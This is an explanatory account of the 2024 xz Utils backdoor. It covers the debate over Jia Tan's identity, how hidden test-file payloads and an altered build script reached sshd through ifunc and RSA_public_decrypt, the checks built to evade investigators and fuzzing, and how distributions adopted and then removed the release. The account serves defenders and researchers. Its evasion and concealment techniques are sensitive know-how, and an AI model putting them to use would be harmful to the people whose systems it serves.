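Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, found 690 commits with Jia Tan as author. This is more than other counts because the search covered every branch and included some changes twice. Of these commits, 676 had the time zone UTC+8, which covers China, Taiwan, the Philippines and part of Siberia. Ten had UTC+3 and four had UTC+2. The UTC+3 commits were all from summer and the UTC+2 commits all from winter, which fits a country that moves its clocks forward in summer. Colomar ruled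 out Moscow, which does not change its clocks, and suggested that Jia Tan lived in China, worked for Israel and travelled there for special tasks.

Two details seemed to support this. One of the most recent commits in the unusual time zones was very large, adding more than 500 lines. On 27 June 2023, commits from the two regions were only an hour and a half apart. Nobody could travel between them in that time, so Colomar thought at least two people might be sharing the account.

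Joey Hess (2024) pointed out a simpler explanation in the same discussion. Collin had committed many of these changes himself, apparently after receiving them by email, and his computer could have put its own time zone on them. Finland, where Collin lives, also uses UTC+2 in winter and UTC+3 in summer. The large commit was the faster decoder, which Collin had corrected before adding it under Jia Tan's name. Vegard Nossum (2024) reported that Collin had already hinted at the cause, "normal boring maintainer edits", and asked people to wait for his own account.

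That left four recent commits with UTC+2 timestamps where Git named Jia Tan, not Collin, as the committer. Colomar at first argued that these commits were important. He reasoned that the attackers had not expected anyone to find the backdoor, so they had little reason to plant a false clue, and that a slip might have exposed a computer at an intelligence agency.

On 12 April Colomar withdrew the argument in a message that Jacob Bachmeyer (2024) quoted in reply. Jia Tan had reapplied some of Collin's commits with a Git option that copies the author's date into the committer's date. For example, Collin wrote a change at 23:21:26 Finnish time on 5 March, and Jia Tan's copy had the same time. The UTC+2 dates were a "red herring", and everything Jia Tan had personally done was in UTC+8. Bachmeyer remarked that the mistake had already received quite a bit of press.

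Even the UTC+8 setting is weak evidence of where Jia Tan lived. Chris Down (2024) objected that nobody checks the times in Git and that any competent agency would have disguised them. Down thought it would be better to use the times when other people's systems received the work, since these are harder to fake. Colomar also said that server logs might show an internet address Jia Tan used to upload changes.

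### The hours and the writing style

Bachmeyer, whose results Colomar quoted, had tried to avoid the problem by ignoring the stated time zones and looking only at when the commits were made. About 85% of those Jia Tan had committed fell between 12:00 and 17:00 UTC, or about 91% if the busy months of 2024 are excluded. In UTC+8, this is from 20:00 to 01:00. Bachmeyer thought these were unlikely office hours and that the sharp drop at 17:00 UTC looked like the end of a working day somewhere else. But a working day that began at nine would put the office in UTC−3, which covers parts of eastern South America and some Atlantic islands, and Bachmeyer thought none of these places was a likely base.

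The same hours fit a volunteer in East Asia with a day job, which is what Jia Tan appeared to be. They are also the afternoon and early evening in Finland. An operator anywhere might have chosen them to fit that appearance or because they were convenient for working with Collin. Bachmeyer was not fully confident in the analysis and called the pattern a weak indicator.

Bachmeyer also objected to the Israeli theory because of the days Jia Tan worked. Jia Tan was often active late on what seemed to be Friday night and mostly took Sundays off. Security researchers who have attributed other attacks to Israel have cited the opposite pattern, with no activity on Friday evenings or Saturdays and normal work on Sundays. Jia Tan's schedule is evidence against an observant Jewish operator, but it doesn't rule out Israel.

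Welsh and colleagues found two writing styles in Jia Tan's GitHub issues. One was mostly cheerful, dominated early 2023 and returned when Jia Tan inserted the backdoor. The other was more often negative and took over in the middle of 2023. The difference could mean two authors or only two moods. Because the project moved to GitHub only after the pressure emails, the comparison cannot show whether Jia Tan also wrote as Kumar or Ens.

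### The theory of a state service

Many observers suspected an intelligence service because the operation was patient, skilful and well concealed. Dave Aitel, an American security researcher, thought it resembled the work of APT29, a hacking group believed to serve Russia's foreign intelligence agency. The journalist Thomas Claburn wrote that the attacker could have been any state or a private group with considerable resources.

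Government backing is a reasonable guess, based on the kind of operation this was and not on any known link. Few criminals would spend over two years on a project with no income until the end. But the operation may have taken less effort than it appears, because much of the work was undemanding. One or two capable people could have kept it up alongside other work. An agency could also run several such identities at once and wait to see which succeeded, although nobody has shown that this happened here.

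The Nightly, an Australian news outlet, reported that a Chinese citizen had boasted in an online chat of being responsible for the attack. The outlet had separate evidence that this person was the son of a senior Chinese official and had the state's protection, but that evidence did not concern the attack. Only someone with a particular secret key could use the backdoor, so the attacker could prove responsibility by signing a message with that key, which would be much stronger evidence than a boast in a chat.

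Mastronardi (2026) writes in *Half a Second*, a book about the backdoor, that nobody has identified the operator and argues that perhaps nobody ever will.

People on the Openwall list disagreed about whether it was worth trying to identify those responsible. Down thought a security list was the wrong place for an "identity witch hunt". Another participant argued that knowing the attacker's country would help little, because developers need to protect all open-source software whoever the attackers are, and that searching other projects for similar code would be more useful. Bachmeyer replied that if anyone could find enough evidence to identify the attackers, the political scandal might deter others from trying the same thing.

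## How the hidden code got from a compression library into the login server

Commit access let Jia Tan change xz Utils, but the target was sshd, which belongs to a separate project, OpenSSH. OpenSSH's developers did not use liblzma and had given Jia Tan no permission over their code. Hidden code in liblzma could reach sshd only because of choices other people had made for their own reasons.

Analysts worked out most of the route within days. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced what happened inside sshd. Cox (2024), in *The xz attack shell script*, explained what happened earlier, while a distribution was building its package. The compiled part of the backdoor took longer to understand. The programmer smx-smx, in *[WIP] XZ Backdoor Analysis and symbol mapping*, was still updating a list of its functions in January 2026.

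### Why sshd loaded liblzma at all

On most Linux systems, a program called systemd starts and tracks other services. Some services have to wait until sshd is running, so it helps if sshd notifies systemd when it is ready. By early 2024, Debian and several other distributions had patched sshd to do this through systemd's library, libsystemd, which OpenSSH's own version did not use.

A program that loads a library also loads everything the library depends on. Other parts of libsystemd needed the compression library liblzma, so sshd on these systems loaded it at startup. Sshd did not use liblzma, but the library's code had the same full control of the machine that sshd needs to log in any user.

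The patch dealt with startup notifications, so a reviewer had no reason to think about compression. Systemd's developers wanted libsystemd to have fewer dependencies, and by early March 2024 they had accepted a change that would have removed its dependency on the compression library.

According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not patch sshd in this way, so their sshd did not load liblzma. Arch and Gentoo did package the affected versions of xz Utils. Arch switched to building from the repository instead of the release archive only on 28 March, the day before Freund's public warning, and Patrakov (2024) confirmed the switch on the Openwall list two days later. But the hidden build code acted only when someone was making a Debian or RPM package (RPM is the format Fedora uses), and Arch and Gentoo use neither. Their users therefore had two separate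 protections, though neither was designed for this purpose.

### The ifunc patches of June 2023

Loading a library does not normally run the functions in it. Since sshd never used liblzma to compress anything, the attacker needed code that would run anyway, and patches from June 2023 made this possible.

Liblzma uses a checksum called a CRC to detect damaged data. Newer processors have instructions that calculate it faster, so the library contains more than one version of the CRC function and must pick one that suits the machine. The GNU programming tools offer a feature for this called an indirect function, or ifunc. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer writes a small "resolver" function to choose between the versions. The dynamic loader, which puts a program and its libraries together in memory, calls the resolver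 at startup. Liblzma's resolver would therefore run inside sshd even though sshd never needed the checksum.

On 22 June 2023, an account called Hans Jansen sent two patches that used an ifunc to choose the CRC function. Collin merged them and reworked the final commit, which Jia Tan then merged.

Collin saw the patches as a plausible speed improvement from an outsider. He reviewed them, and his notes on the Tukaani website record several follow-up commits of his own and some genuine fixes the code later needed. Cox also thinks the change could have been innocent by itself. The main reason for suspicion is that Hans Jansen had no other presence on the internet and returned in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the backdoored release.

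A skeptical reviewer might have noticed that the patches did very little for the project. When Collin removed ifunc support in May 2024, he stressed in the project's log that he was not doing so for security reasons (reproduced on a mirror site in *Compare commits*, 2024). The feature required quite a lot of extra code and made no difference to normal compression. It might have mattered only to another application that called the CRC functions directly. But maintainers accept plenty of small optimizations, and refusing one can take longer than merging it.

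A participant on Openwall's mailing list was unsure whether the backdoor needed ifunc. A programmer can also mark a function as a "constructor", which runs automatically when the library loads. But constructors normally run after the loader has linked everything, and the backdoor had to act before that, so using one would probably have required an extra step.

### The change to the fuzz-testing configuration

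By July 2023 Jia Tan was the xz Utils contact for oss-fuzz, Google's automated bug-testing service. On 7 July Jia Tan asked oss-fuzz to turn off ifunc when building xz Utils, saying that ifunc did not work with address sanitizer, a tool that detects bad memory accesses during testing. This was believable because ifunc is fragile and known to cause trouble with such tools.

A program at oss-fuzz confirmed that Jia Tan was a listed contact for xz Utils and had contributed to its configuration before. It labelled the request "ready to merge", and the request was soon merged. Lins and colleagues cite Jonathan Metzman, a Google security engineer, who later explained that developers decide which parts of their project oss-fuzz tests. To anyone who looked at it, the request appeared to be a maintainer adjusting their own project's tests.

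Lins and colleagues think the change helped keep the backdoor from being found. The participant on Openwall's list went further and suggested that ifunc was a covert flag. The hidden build code stopped if ifunc was off, so turning it off for fuzzing also kept the backdoor out of the versions Google tested.

That is true, but the backdoor would almost certainly have stayed out of Google's builds anyway, because the same code also stopped unless someone was building a Debian or RPM package, and the part that started it was never in the repository. The change may have been more useful for keeping the fuzzers away from the ifunc code, which had real bugs. One of those bugs, not the backdoor, appears to have caused the crashes that Gentoo users began to see in version 5.6.0.

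### The payload in the test files

A decompressor has to handle damaged files, so its developers keep a collection of them for testing. The collection in xz Utils existed long before Jia Tan arrived. According to its README, many of the files had been made by hand, byte by byte, so there was no better "source code" than the files themselves. A reviewer could run a new test file through the decompressor but had no readable source code to inspect.

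On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several files with the message "Tests: Add a few test files". Two of them contained the attack.

The first was bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz. Jia Tan accurately described it in the README as a file with three compressed streams, of which the outer two were valid and the middle one contained corrupt data. The outer streams held little more than the words "Hello" and "World" between rows of hash signs. The middle stream was a compressed script in which Jia Tan had swapped a few byte values for others, and reversing the swaps repaired it. Even an expert who examined the file would have found corrupt data where Jia Tan had described it.

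The other, good-large_compressed.lzma, decompressed normally. Its contents alternated between one kilobyte of filler and two kilobytes of payload. In version 5.6.1 the payload totaled 33,707 bytes and held a longer script and the backdoor itself, a compiled file of about 88 kilobytes when unpacked. Jia Tan had compressed and scrambled both again, so someone who extracted the payload would still not have recognized them. The routine for unscrambling the compiled file resembled RC4, an old cipher, but Jia Tan had written it in awk, a simple text-processing language.

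Freund wrote that version 5.6.0 did not use the two files in any test. Collin points out in his notes that the project's test script tries to decompress every file in the directory. Freund may have meant that nobody had written a test specifically for them. Jia Tan added one on 9 March to check that xz could stop correctly after the first stream of the "corrupt" file. This test gave the file an obvious purpose, and Collin later removed it as part of the backdoor.

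Jia Tan also replaced both files that day because the hidden code was causing memory errors, but presented the replacement as an improvement in openness. According to the commit message, the originals came from random data on Jia Tan's own machine, and the new ones used a fixed starting value so that others could reproduce them.

Jia Tan could not keep inventing reasons to replace binary files. In version 5.6.1, the hidden scripts also searched the test directory for two new pairs of markers and ran anything they found between them. Jia Tan could then add a later update in a new test file, which would attract less attention than changing an old one. Fernhout (2024) extracted the scripts from both versions, posted them to the Openwall list, and found no files with those markers, so Jia Tan had not yet used this way of updating the backdoor.

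### January or February

Accounts differ on when the malicious commits began. Cox dates the start of the attack to 23 February, while the last phase in Przymus and Durieux's account begins in January.

Collin's removal commit of April 2024 undoes eight commits, two from January, one from February and five from March. The January commits concern test files for RISC-V, a processor design. xz Utils had just added a filter that makes RISC-V programs compress better. Jia Tan wrote both January commits, on 22 and 23 January, according to a copy of the Git log in *xz 5.6.1 "good" tests* (oogali, 2024).

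The RISC-V files do test the filter, but according to Collin, the test data would fit into much smaller files. In his notes, Collin calls one January commit the first to prepare for the backdoor. He writes that the change made the next day followed his remark about the files' dictionary size, a setting that affects how much memory decompression needs, and that this remark gave Jia Tan a good excuse to update something in the backdoor code.

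If Collin is right about what the extra data was for, the malicious commits began on 22 January. Distributions unknowingly built the backdoor from two files added on 23 February.

### The altered build script

Collin, writing as Larhzu, notes that the test files are harmless without the trigger code, which was never in the Git repository. Jia Tan put that code in the release archives instead.

Like most complex Unix software, xz Utils comes with a script called "configure" that examines a machine and prepares the build. The GNU tool Autoconf generates this script using smaller files whose names end in .m4. One of these, build-to-host.m4, comes from Gnulib, a shared collection of GNU code, and normally appears only in the archive. Jia Tan's archives contained an altered copy.

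Jia Tan also added build-to-host.m4 to the repository's list of files for Git to ignore. Lins and colleagues describe this as an essential preparation because it kept the altered file out of the repository. But Collin's notes say the entry is correct, because the project's setup script creates the genuine file along with several others. A reviewer who knew the build system well would have approved the entry.

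A suspicious packager who compared the altered helper with Gnulib's original would have found a higher version number, a newer copyright date and some extra lines that were hard to understand, with comments in the style of the surrounding code. Cox calls the differences "fairly plausible", and build files of this kind are hard to understand even when they are harmless.

The added lines contained no suspicious names. They located the "corrupt" test file by searching the whole source directory for a marker of hash signs and five characters that only that file contained. They took the name of the xz program, which was needed to decompress the file, from the file's extension. Another command appeared to deal with line endings but only read the file.

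The security researcher Gynvael Coldwind separated these scripts into stages in an analysis that Solar Designer (2024) posted to the Openwall list and called probably the most elaborate so far. The altered helper repaired the script in the "corrupt" file and ran it. That script then unpacked the longer script from the other file.

The longer script ran twice. During the configure step, it inserted lines into the Makefile, the list of instructions for compiling liblzma. It spread them through the file so that nobody would see them all together, and gave them names similar to those of nearby lines. One name ended in "dir", for directory, but referred to a file.

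When the build reached liblzma, the new lines ran the script again, and it extracted the compiled backdoor. It then made altered copies of the two source files that contained the CRC resolvers and passed them straight to the compiler. The main change added an extra underscore to the start of one function's name, so the resolvers called the hidden code. The script combined the result with the backdoor, replaced the normal compiled files, and let the build continue.

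The script did not change the source files on disk, so a packager who read them after the build would have found the project's own code. It backed up the compiled files it replaced under almost the same names, with a hyphen in place of an underscore, and later deleted the backups. If a step failed, it tried to restore the original files and continue the build without an error message.

The backdoor had to fit code that Collin was also editing. On 11 January 2024 he renamed one of the CRC source files, and the script in the released version looks for the new name. Cox assumes that Jia Tan had been working on the backdoor for some time and had to adapt it. Collin wrote in his notes that Jia Tan at first disliked his rearrangement of the CRC code, then reconsidered in January. The objection may have been about style, as many of their disagreements were.

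### When the backdoor acted

The scripts and the compiled code both checked their surroundings before doing anything. Freund and Cox found the following main conditions:

| Stage | Condition | What it excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Building liblzma | A Debian or RPM package build | Ordinary builds by developers and investigators |
| Building liblzma | Linux on a 64-bit x86 processor | Machines on which the compiled code could not work |
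| Building liblzma | The gcc compiler and the GNU linker | Builds with other tools, such as clang |
| Building liblzma | Ifunc turned on, with the expected CRC code | Google's fuzzing builds, and distributions that had removed ifunc |
| Starting a program | The program is /usr/sbin/sshd | The xz command and most other programs that load liblzma |
| Starting a program | No terminal type in the program's settings | An sshd that someone had started by hand |
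| Starting a program | No loader debugging options, and no sign of certain debuggers | Many attempts to watch the code at work |

Some of these conditions were technically necessary, but others seem to have been there mainly to frustrate investigators. Freund thought the check for a package build probably had this purpose, because anyone who compiled the archive in the usual way would get a clean library.

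When systemd starts sshd, there is no terminal, but a person testing sshd normally starts it from one. Because the hidden code checked for a terminal, Freund at first saw no slowdown when he started sshd outside systemd, although the code ran briefly. He reproduced the slowdown by starting sshd with almost all of its usual settings removed.

Some of the checks were poorly written. In version 5.6.1, the first script checked five times in a row that it was running on Linux. The longer script had another copy of this check, but the programmer Jakub Wilk noticed that the copy had no effect because it lacked the necessary spaces.

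### The function in sshd that the backdoor replaced

When a program calls a function in a library, it looks up the function's address in a table that the loader has filled in. An attacker who finds a memory bug in the program may be able to redirect the call by overwriting the address. To prevent this, distributions build sshd so that the loader fills in the whole table at startup and then makes it read-only.

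This protection created the backdoor's opportunity, because filling in the table early makes the loader call the ifunc resolvers early too, while the table is still writable. The hidden build script made sure of this by adding the same setting to liblzma if it was missing.

Freund traced the next steps in a running copy of sshd. The loader called the two CRC resolvers. To check which features the processor supported, the resolvers now called _get_cpuid, a function in the backdoor. The first call did little more than return the correct result. The second call also checked the conditions in the table above and searched the program's memory for the functions the backdoor needed. This search was slow, and the delay led Freund to investigate.

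At this point the loader had linked liblzma but not sshd's own functions, so the address the hidden code needed to change was not yet in the table. To wait for it, the code attached itself to the loader's auditing feature, which reports each function as the loader links it. When the loader reached a function called RSA_public_decrypt, the code replaced that function's address with its own and detached itself, before the loader made the table read-only.

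Sshd uses RSA_public_decrypt to verify a signature when someone tries to log in with an RSA key, a common type of login key. It calls the function before deciding whether to let the person in, so the attacker did not need an account. Users could still log in as before. During an ordinary login, Freund saw the hidden code call the cryptographic library, presumably to carry out the normal check.

No review of OpenSSH would have found this, because its source code and the sshd program on disk were both clean. The altered address existed only in memory while sshd was running. In the compiled liblzma, the backdoor's routines had names that suited a compression library. According to the list by smx-smx, what looked like a "block param encoder" set up the backdoor, and a "stream decode" function only counted bits. Jia Tan removed such names in version 5.6.1.

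### The attacker's private key

When Freund gave his warning, he did not yet know what the replacement function checked for. He guessed that it gave the attacker some way in, because it ran before sshd had authenticated anyone. Others soon found that it checked for a command inside the certificate a person presents when trying to log in. If the command came from the attacker, the function passed it to the operating system, which ran it with sshd's full rights.

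The function identified the right person with a pair of cryptographic keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot produce one. The backdoor contained only the public key, so people who analyzed it could recognize a valid command but not create one. To see the last step work, researchers had to replace the public key in their own copy with one whose private key they had.

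The key kept other attackers from using the backdoor and helped hide it. Without the right signature, a login attempt got the usual response from sshd, so a tester sending invalid certificates would have had almost no chance of triggering a command. The slower response was still a clue, but only to someone who knew sshd's normal speed.

### The typo in the Landlock check

Jia Tan made another harmful change in the same week as the first backdoored release. It involved Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up some of its own access. When xz uses Landlock, a malicious compressed file that takes over xz can do less damage. The build must check whether the system supports Landlock before turning it on.

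The existing check looked only for a file that describes Landlock to programmers. Some systems have the file without supporting the feature, and Collin's notes confirm that the two maintainers had discussed the need for a fix. Jia Tan's version tried to compile a short test program instead. In the version for CMake, one of the project's two build systems, a stray full stop on a line of its own prevented the test program from ever compiling. The build therefore always treated Landlock as missing and left it out without a warning.

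The change was in readable code and came with an accurate explanation of why the project needed it. A reviewer would have had to notice one dot among about twenty new lines, and nothing would have visibly failed. According to Cox, Collin is listed in Git as the committer and probably just missed the dot. He had caught the one-byte error in the faster decoder that same month.

Velvindron (2024), also on the Openwall list, quotes a Git record that dates the change to 26 February 2024. Cox gives 28 February, which may be when Collin added the change to the repository. Cox also places the typo in the configure script, but the lines that sjw (2024) posted to the list show it in the CMake file, which Collin repaired on 30 March.

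The typo did little damage. It appeared only in version 5.6.1, and sjw knew of no distribution that built xz Utils with CMake. The same test worked under the usual build system. Landlock protects the xz command, not liblzma, so the change played no part in the attack on sshd. Cox thinks the change was preparation for something else, but nobody has found out what.

Collin called the check "sabotaged", although he did not include it among the eight commits he removed as part of the backdoor. The stray dot could have been a typing mistake. The main evidence for sabotage is that Jia Tan wrote the check two days after publishing the first backdoored release.

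## How the backdoored release spread through Linux distributions and was found

Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024. Before the backdoor could reach servers, packagers had to choose the new version and build it, and Jia Tan had no permission to do either for them. Over the next five weeks, several distributions added the release to their development versions. During that time, systemd's developers accepted a change that could close the backdoor's route into sshd, and a memory checker began to report errors in the hidden code.

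### How distributions adopted version 5.6.0

Debian was the first distribution to package the backdoored release. According to Debian's package history (2025), Sebastian Andrzej Siewior packaged version 5.6.0 for the unstable collection early on 26 February, two days after its release. Siewior had already packaged two test versions of xz Utils, on 31 January and 15 February, and there is no sign that anyone had to ask for 5.6.0.

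The same history shows that Debian was also short of people. The package's official maintainer had last uploaded a version in January 2019. For the next five years, every new version was a "non-maintainer upload", Debian's term for work by someone not in charge of the package. Siewior did most of this work and announced taking over the package only in the entry for 5.6.1.

Ubuntu takes most of its packages from Debian. On 29 February, Nader (2024), an Ubuntu developer, asked for the new version in *Please sync xz-utils 5.6.0-0.2 from Debian experimental* because it decompressed files 60% faster in tests on ordinary 64-bit PCs. In Launchpad's copy of the request, Nader noted that a colleague had then pointed out that Ubuntu's systems had already copied it automatically. The speedup was real, and at least part of it came from the faster decoder that Jia Tan had written for Collin. Jia Tan's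 honest work had therefore given packagers a good reason to want the backdoored release.

Fedora added the release only after Jia Tan requested it. Jia Tan began emailing Richard W.M. Jones, a Red Hat developer, on 27 February, according to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. On 4 March, Jones (2024) told other Fedora developers that the update was "supposed to be a safe change" and that they had added it to Fedora 40 "at the request of the xz author". A Fedora packager later wrote on Hacker News (2024) that the requests went on for several weeks and praised the version's "great new features".

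Rawhide, Fedora's development collection, would probably have picked up 5.6.0 without Jia Tan's emails. The emails mattered most for Fedora 40, which ordinary users would be installing that spring. It was close to its beta release, when a distribution normally becomes more cautious about new versions.

### The change to libsystemd

On 29 February a developer using the name teknoraver proposed that libsystemd load compression libraries only when it needed them. With this change, sshd would no longer load liblzma through libsystemd. Systemd's developers accepted the change on 5 March.

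The stated purpose of the systemd proposal was to shrink the small file system that Linux loads at the start of booting, by leaving out libraries that it did not really use. The proposal was unrelated to security. After the backdoor became public, a reader commenting on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024) was about to thank systemd for its quick response, then noticed that the change was a month old.

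The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the coming systemd change had made the attackers hurry, and Solar Designer, who runs the Openwall list, made a similar guess. The dates limit how much the change could explain, because Jia Tan had published 5.6.0 and started writing to Fedora before teknoraver proposed it. Cox did find two mentions of the plan from late January, so an attacker who followed systemd closely could have known about it earlier. But if Collin is right that Jia Tan's first preparations in the repository were from 22 January, there was little time for the plan to have determined the schedule. It could more easily explain the urgency in March.

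Accepting the change also did not remove liblzma from any existing server. Systemd's developers planned to include the change in version 256, which was still unreleased when Freund published his warning. A distribution preparing a spring release with an older systemd would have kept the link to liblzma unless its packagers copied the change themselves.

Lennart Poettering, systemd's lead developer, warned that sshd might still load liblzma through libselinux, a library for a Linux access-control system. Solar Designer checked a few machines and found that libselinux did not load liblzma on them, but thought it might on others. If it did, liblzma would have loaded too late in sshd's startup for the existing backdoor to work, and Jia Tan would have had to redesign the backdoor.

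### The Valgrind errors

On 4 March, Scott (2024) reported in *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* that about 130 of roughly 1,000 tests at Performance Co-Pilot, a system-monitoring project, had begun to fail over the weekend. The failures were on Rawhide, which had just received a new liblzma. Errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how a program uses memory as it runs, indicated that the library was writing to memory it should not have touched.

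Jones first tried some of xz's own tests and found no error. Later that day, Jones saw the problem in another project and reduced it to a one-line program that did nothing. When this program was linked with liblzma, Valgrind reported 112 errors, and the trace led to _get_cpuid, the function through which the backdoor started.

The program was writing 136 bytes beyond the end of its stack, the memory that grows and shrinks as functions call each other. Freund later explained that the backdoor had expected a different stack layout. Its many checks for sshd did not prevent the error, because the backdoor had to run in every program that loaded liblzma before it could tell whether that program was sshd.

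Less than fifteen hours after Scott's report, Jones rebuilt the package with ifunc turned off, because the trace pointed to that feature. The hidden build script did nothing when ifunc was off, so the rebuild stopped the errors and removed the backdoor, which Fedora did not yet know was there.

Jones told Jia Tan about the errors and kept the bug report open, since turning off a feature was only a workaround. Jia Tan then needed an innocent explanation that would satisfy people who had seen the trace. The genuine ifunc bug that caused the crashes on Gentoo helped provide one, and Jia Tan fixed it on 5 March.

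On 8 March Jia Tan made a change and claimed it fixed the Valgrind errors. The actual fix came on 9 March, in replacement test files that contained a corrected backdoor. The release notes for 5.6.1, published that day, described an ifunc bug that made liblzma "falsely report an invalid write to Valgrind". Readers could conclude that the memory error had never been real.

Mark Wielaard, who works on Valgrind, read the false fix on 30 March and found it somewhat plausible because Valgrind has a known problem with ifuncs. He thought the explanation should still have seemed suspicious, since there was no real reason for the fault to appear only under Valgrind, but he doubted that he would have noticed.

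Jones accepted 5.6.1 as the fix, and Rawhide received it within hours of its release. The new package turned ifunc back on, so the backdoor returned, now without the errors. Fedora 40 had entered its beta freeze and kept the older package with ifunc off. On 29 March, Jones (2024) wrote that Fedora had been lucky with version 40 and less so with 41. Jones also thought that even days of inspecting the release archive would probably not have exposed the hidden code.

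Fedora's testers had found a fault in the backdoor and reported it to Jia Tan, the backdoor's author. Jia Tan was the natural person to tell because maintainers handle such reports, and the maintainer's explanation would also close the report.

### The requests for version 5.6.1

Debian still had 5.6.0 in mid-March. On 17 March Hans Jansen, the account that had supplied the ifunc patches, submitted *Update to upstream 5.6.1* (Jansen, 2024), which offered Debian four commits that changed 122 files. On 25 March Jansen filed a bug report asking for the new version, and other accounts with no visible history supported the request.

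This resembled the pressure on Collin in 2022, but now the accounts were writing to a packager. They were asking for something routine, since distributions are supposed to take bug fixes from upstream. Jansen had also done much of the work. Siewior packaged 5.6.1 on the evening of 27 March and closed Jansen's bug report.

The effect of the requests is unclear. Siewior had packaged 5.6.0 in two days without any known prompting and might have packaged 5.6.1 soon anyway. But 5.6.1 arrived eighteen days after its release, two days after the bug report.

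On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to take 5.6.1 from Debian. In Launchpad's *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)* (2024), Jia Tan wrote openly as one of the project's maintainers and gave the Valgrind warning as the main reason for the request. Jia Tan correctly explained that the warning affected any program linked with liblzma and could break other projects' automated tests. A fault in the first backdoor had caused the warning, and 5.6.1 contained a second backdoor.

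Debian and Ubuntu already had a backdoored version by then, so these late requests would only have replaced a copy that produced visible errors with one that did not.

### Which systems had the backdoor

Published lists of "affected" systems often include every distribution that packaged 5.6.0 or 5.6.1, although some of those packages were clean. For example, an alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists Arch Linux with openSUSE, but Arch's build process did not trigger the hidden build script.

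Fedora 40 caused the most confusion. Red Hat's *urgent security alert fedora 41 and rawhide users* (2024) lists builds 1 and 2 of 5.6.0 in the beta, but adds that the malicious code did not seem to have taken effect there. Both builds were probably infected, however, because Jones had listed them among those with the Valgrind bug, which the backdoor caused. Build 3, which had ifunc turned off, was clean. According to the discussion of Scott's report, Fedora never moved the first update from testing into Fedora 40's stable repository, though Red Hat warned that some users could have received it.

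Debian's advisory, *xz-utils security update* (Bonaccorso, 2024), lists compromised packages from 5.5.1alpha-0.1, uploaded on 1 February, to 5.6.1-1. The first two versions in that range were older than the two test files that carried the attack. Debian published the advisory on the day of Freund's warning and probably chose the wide range as a precaution. The dates for openSUSE and Kali below come from *XZ Utils Library Security Update Advisory (CVE-2024-3094)*, by the security company AhnLab.

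| Distribution | Versions of xz Utils | Period in 2024 | Backdoor in the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable | 5.6.0, then 5.6.1 | 26 February to 28 March | Yes |
| Debian testing | 5.6.0 | From 5 March until the rollback | Yes |
| Fedora Rawhide (the future Fedora 41) | 5.6.0, builds 1 and 2 | Late February to 4 March | Yes |
| Fedora Rawhide | 5.6.0, build 3 | 4 to 9 March | No |
| Fedora Rawhide | 5.6.1 | From 9 March until the rollback | Yes |
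| Fedora 40 beta | 5.6.0, builds 1 and 2 | Until build 3 replaced them | Probably |
| Fedora 40 beta | 5.6.0, build 3 | From 4 March until the rollback | No |
| Ubuntu 24.04, in development | 5.6.0 | Late February until the rollback | Almost certainly, since Ubuntu built it as a Debian package |
| openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS | 5.6.0 or 5.6.1 | 7 to 28 March | Yes |
| Kali Linux | 5.6.0 or 5.6.1 | 26 to 29 March | Yes |
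| Arch Linux and Gentoo | 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | Until each replaced them | No |
| Debian stable, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, SUSE Linux Enterprise, openSUSE Leap, Amazon Linux | Older versions | – | No |

TechTarget also lists Ubuntu among the unaffected distributions, which is correct only for its finished releases. The development version of 24.04 had included xz 5.6.0.

### How many packages and machines depended on xz

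Enyedi (2026) writes in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend on xz, citing a later paper by Lins, Mayrhofer and Roland. The figure includes packages that depend on xz only indirectly, through other packages. It may also count many programs twice, because the two distributions share most of their software.

The number shows how common xz is and how hard it would be to do without it, not how many packages the backdoor changed. The backdoor changed one library, liblzma, so the claim in Enyedi's conclusion of "backdoor implantation across tens of thousands of dependent packages" is wrong.

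Alex Stamos, an American computer scientist, gave a much larger figure to The New York Times. Stamos said that if nobody had found the backdoor, its makers could have got into any machine running SSH, and put the number of such machines in the hundreds of millions. This hypothetical estimate was too broad. The backdoor could not have worked on many machines with SSH, because they are small devices with incompatible processors or run Arch or a BSD system.

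Nobody has published a reliable count of the machines that installed the backdoor. TechTarget reported that it was unclear how many organizations had downloaded it, and Red Hat later described only "a very limited set" of systems. Nobody is known to have used the backdoor to enter a machine.

### How Freund found it

Freund, who works on the database PostgreSQL, was running tests on a Debian unstable system when he noticed, over several weeks, that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time. According to *Xz utils linux backdoor attempt*, a news account based on his Mastodon posts, he became suspicious because the time was going into liblzma but his performance tools could not show what the library was doing. He also remembered that a PostgreSQL user had made an odd complaint about Valgrind a couple of weeks earlier.

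Freund measured the delay by trying to log in to his own machine under a name that did not exist. The server refused him both times, so the attempts should have taken equally long:

| Test | Without the backdoor's slow step | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Refused login, total time | 0.299 seconds | 0.807 seconds |
| Asking sshd to print its help text | About 0.01 seconds | About 0.5 seconds |

Freund's login client used about a fifth of a second of processor time in both cases, so the extra half second was in the server. That delay also matches the difference in the second test, where sshd only had to start up. Sshd normally starts a fresh copy of itself for each connection, so every login attempt repeated the backdoor's slow search through memory, including attempts by strangers who guessed a wrong username.

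To find the cause, Freund used a feature of Intel processors that records which instructions a program executes. He recorded sshd once with the backdoor active and once without, and looked for where the two runs diverged. He then used a debugger to stop the program just before that point and follow it from there. He told the Openwall list that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer.

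Freund first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's package. When he compared it with the upstream files, he found that the altered build script was already in the archives from xz Utils. He did not report the problem to the project, because one of its maintainers seemed to be responsible.

### Disclosure and rollback

Freund wrote to Debian's security team first. Red Hat dates this message to 27 March, while Cox dates it to 28 March. If Red Hat is right, Siewior packaged 5.6.1 for Debian on the day Freund reported the backdoor to another part of the organisation.

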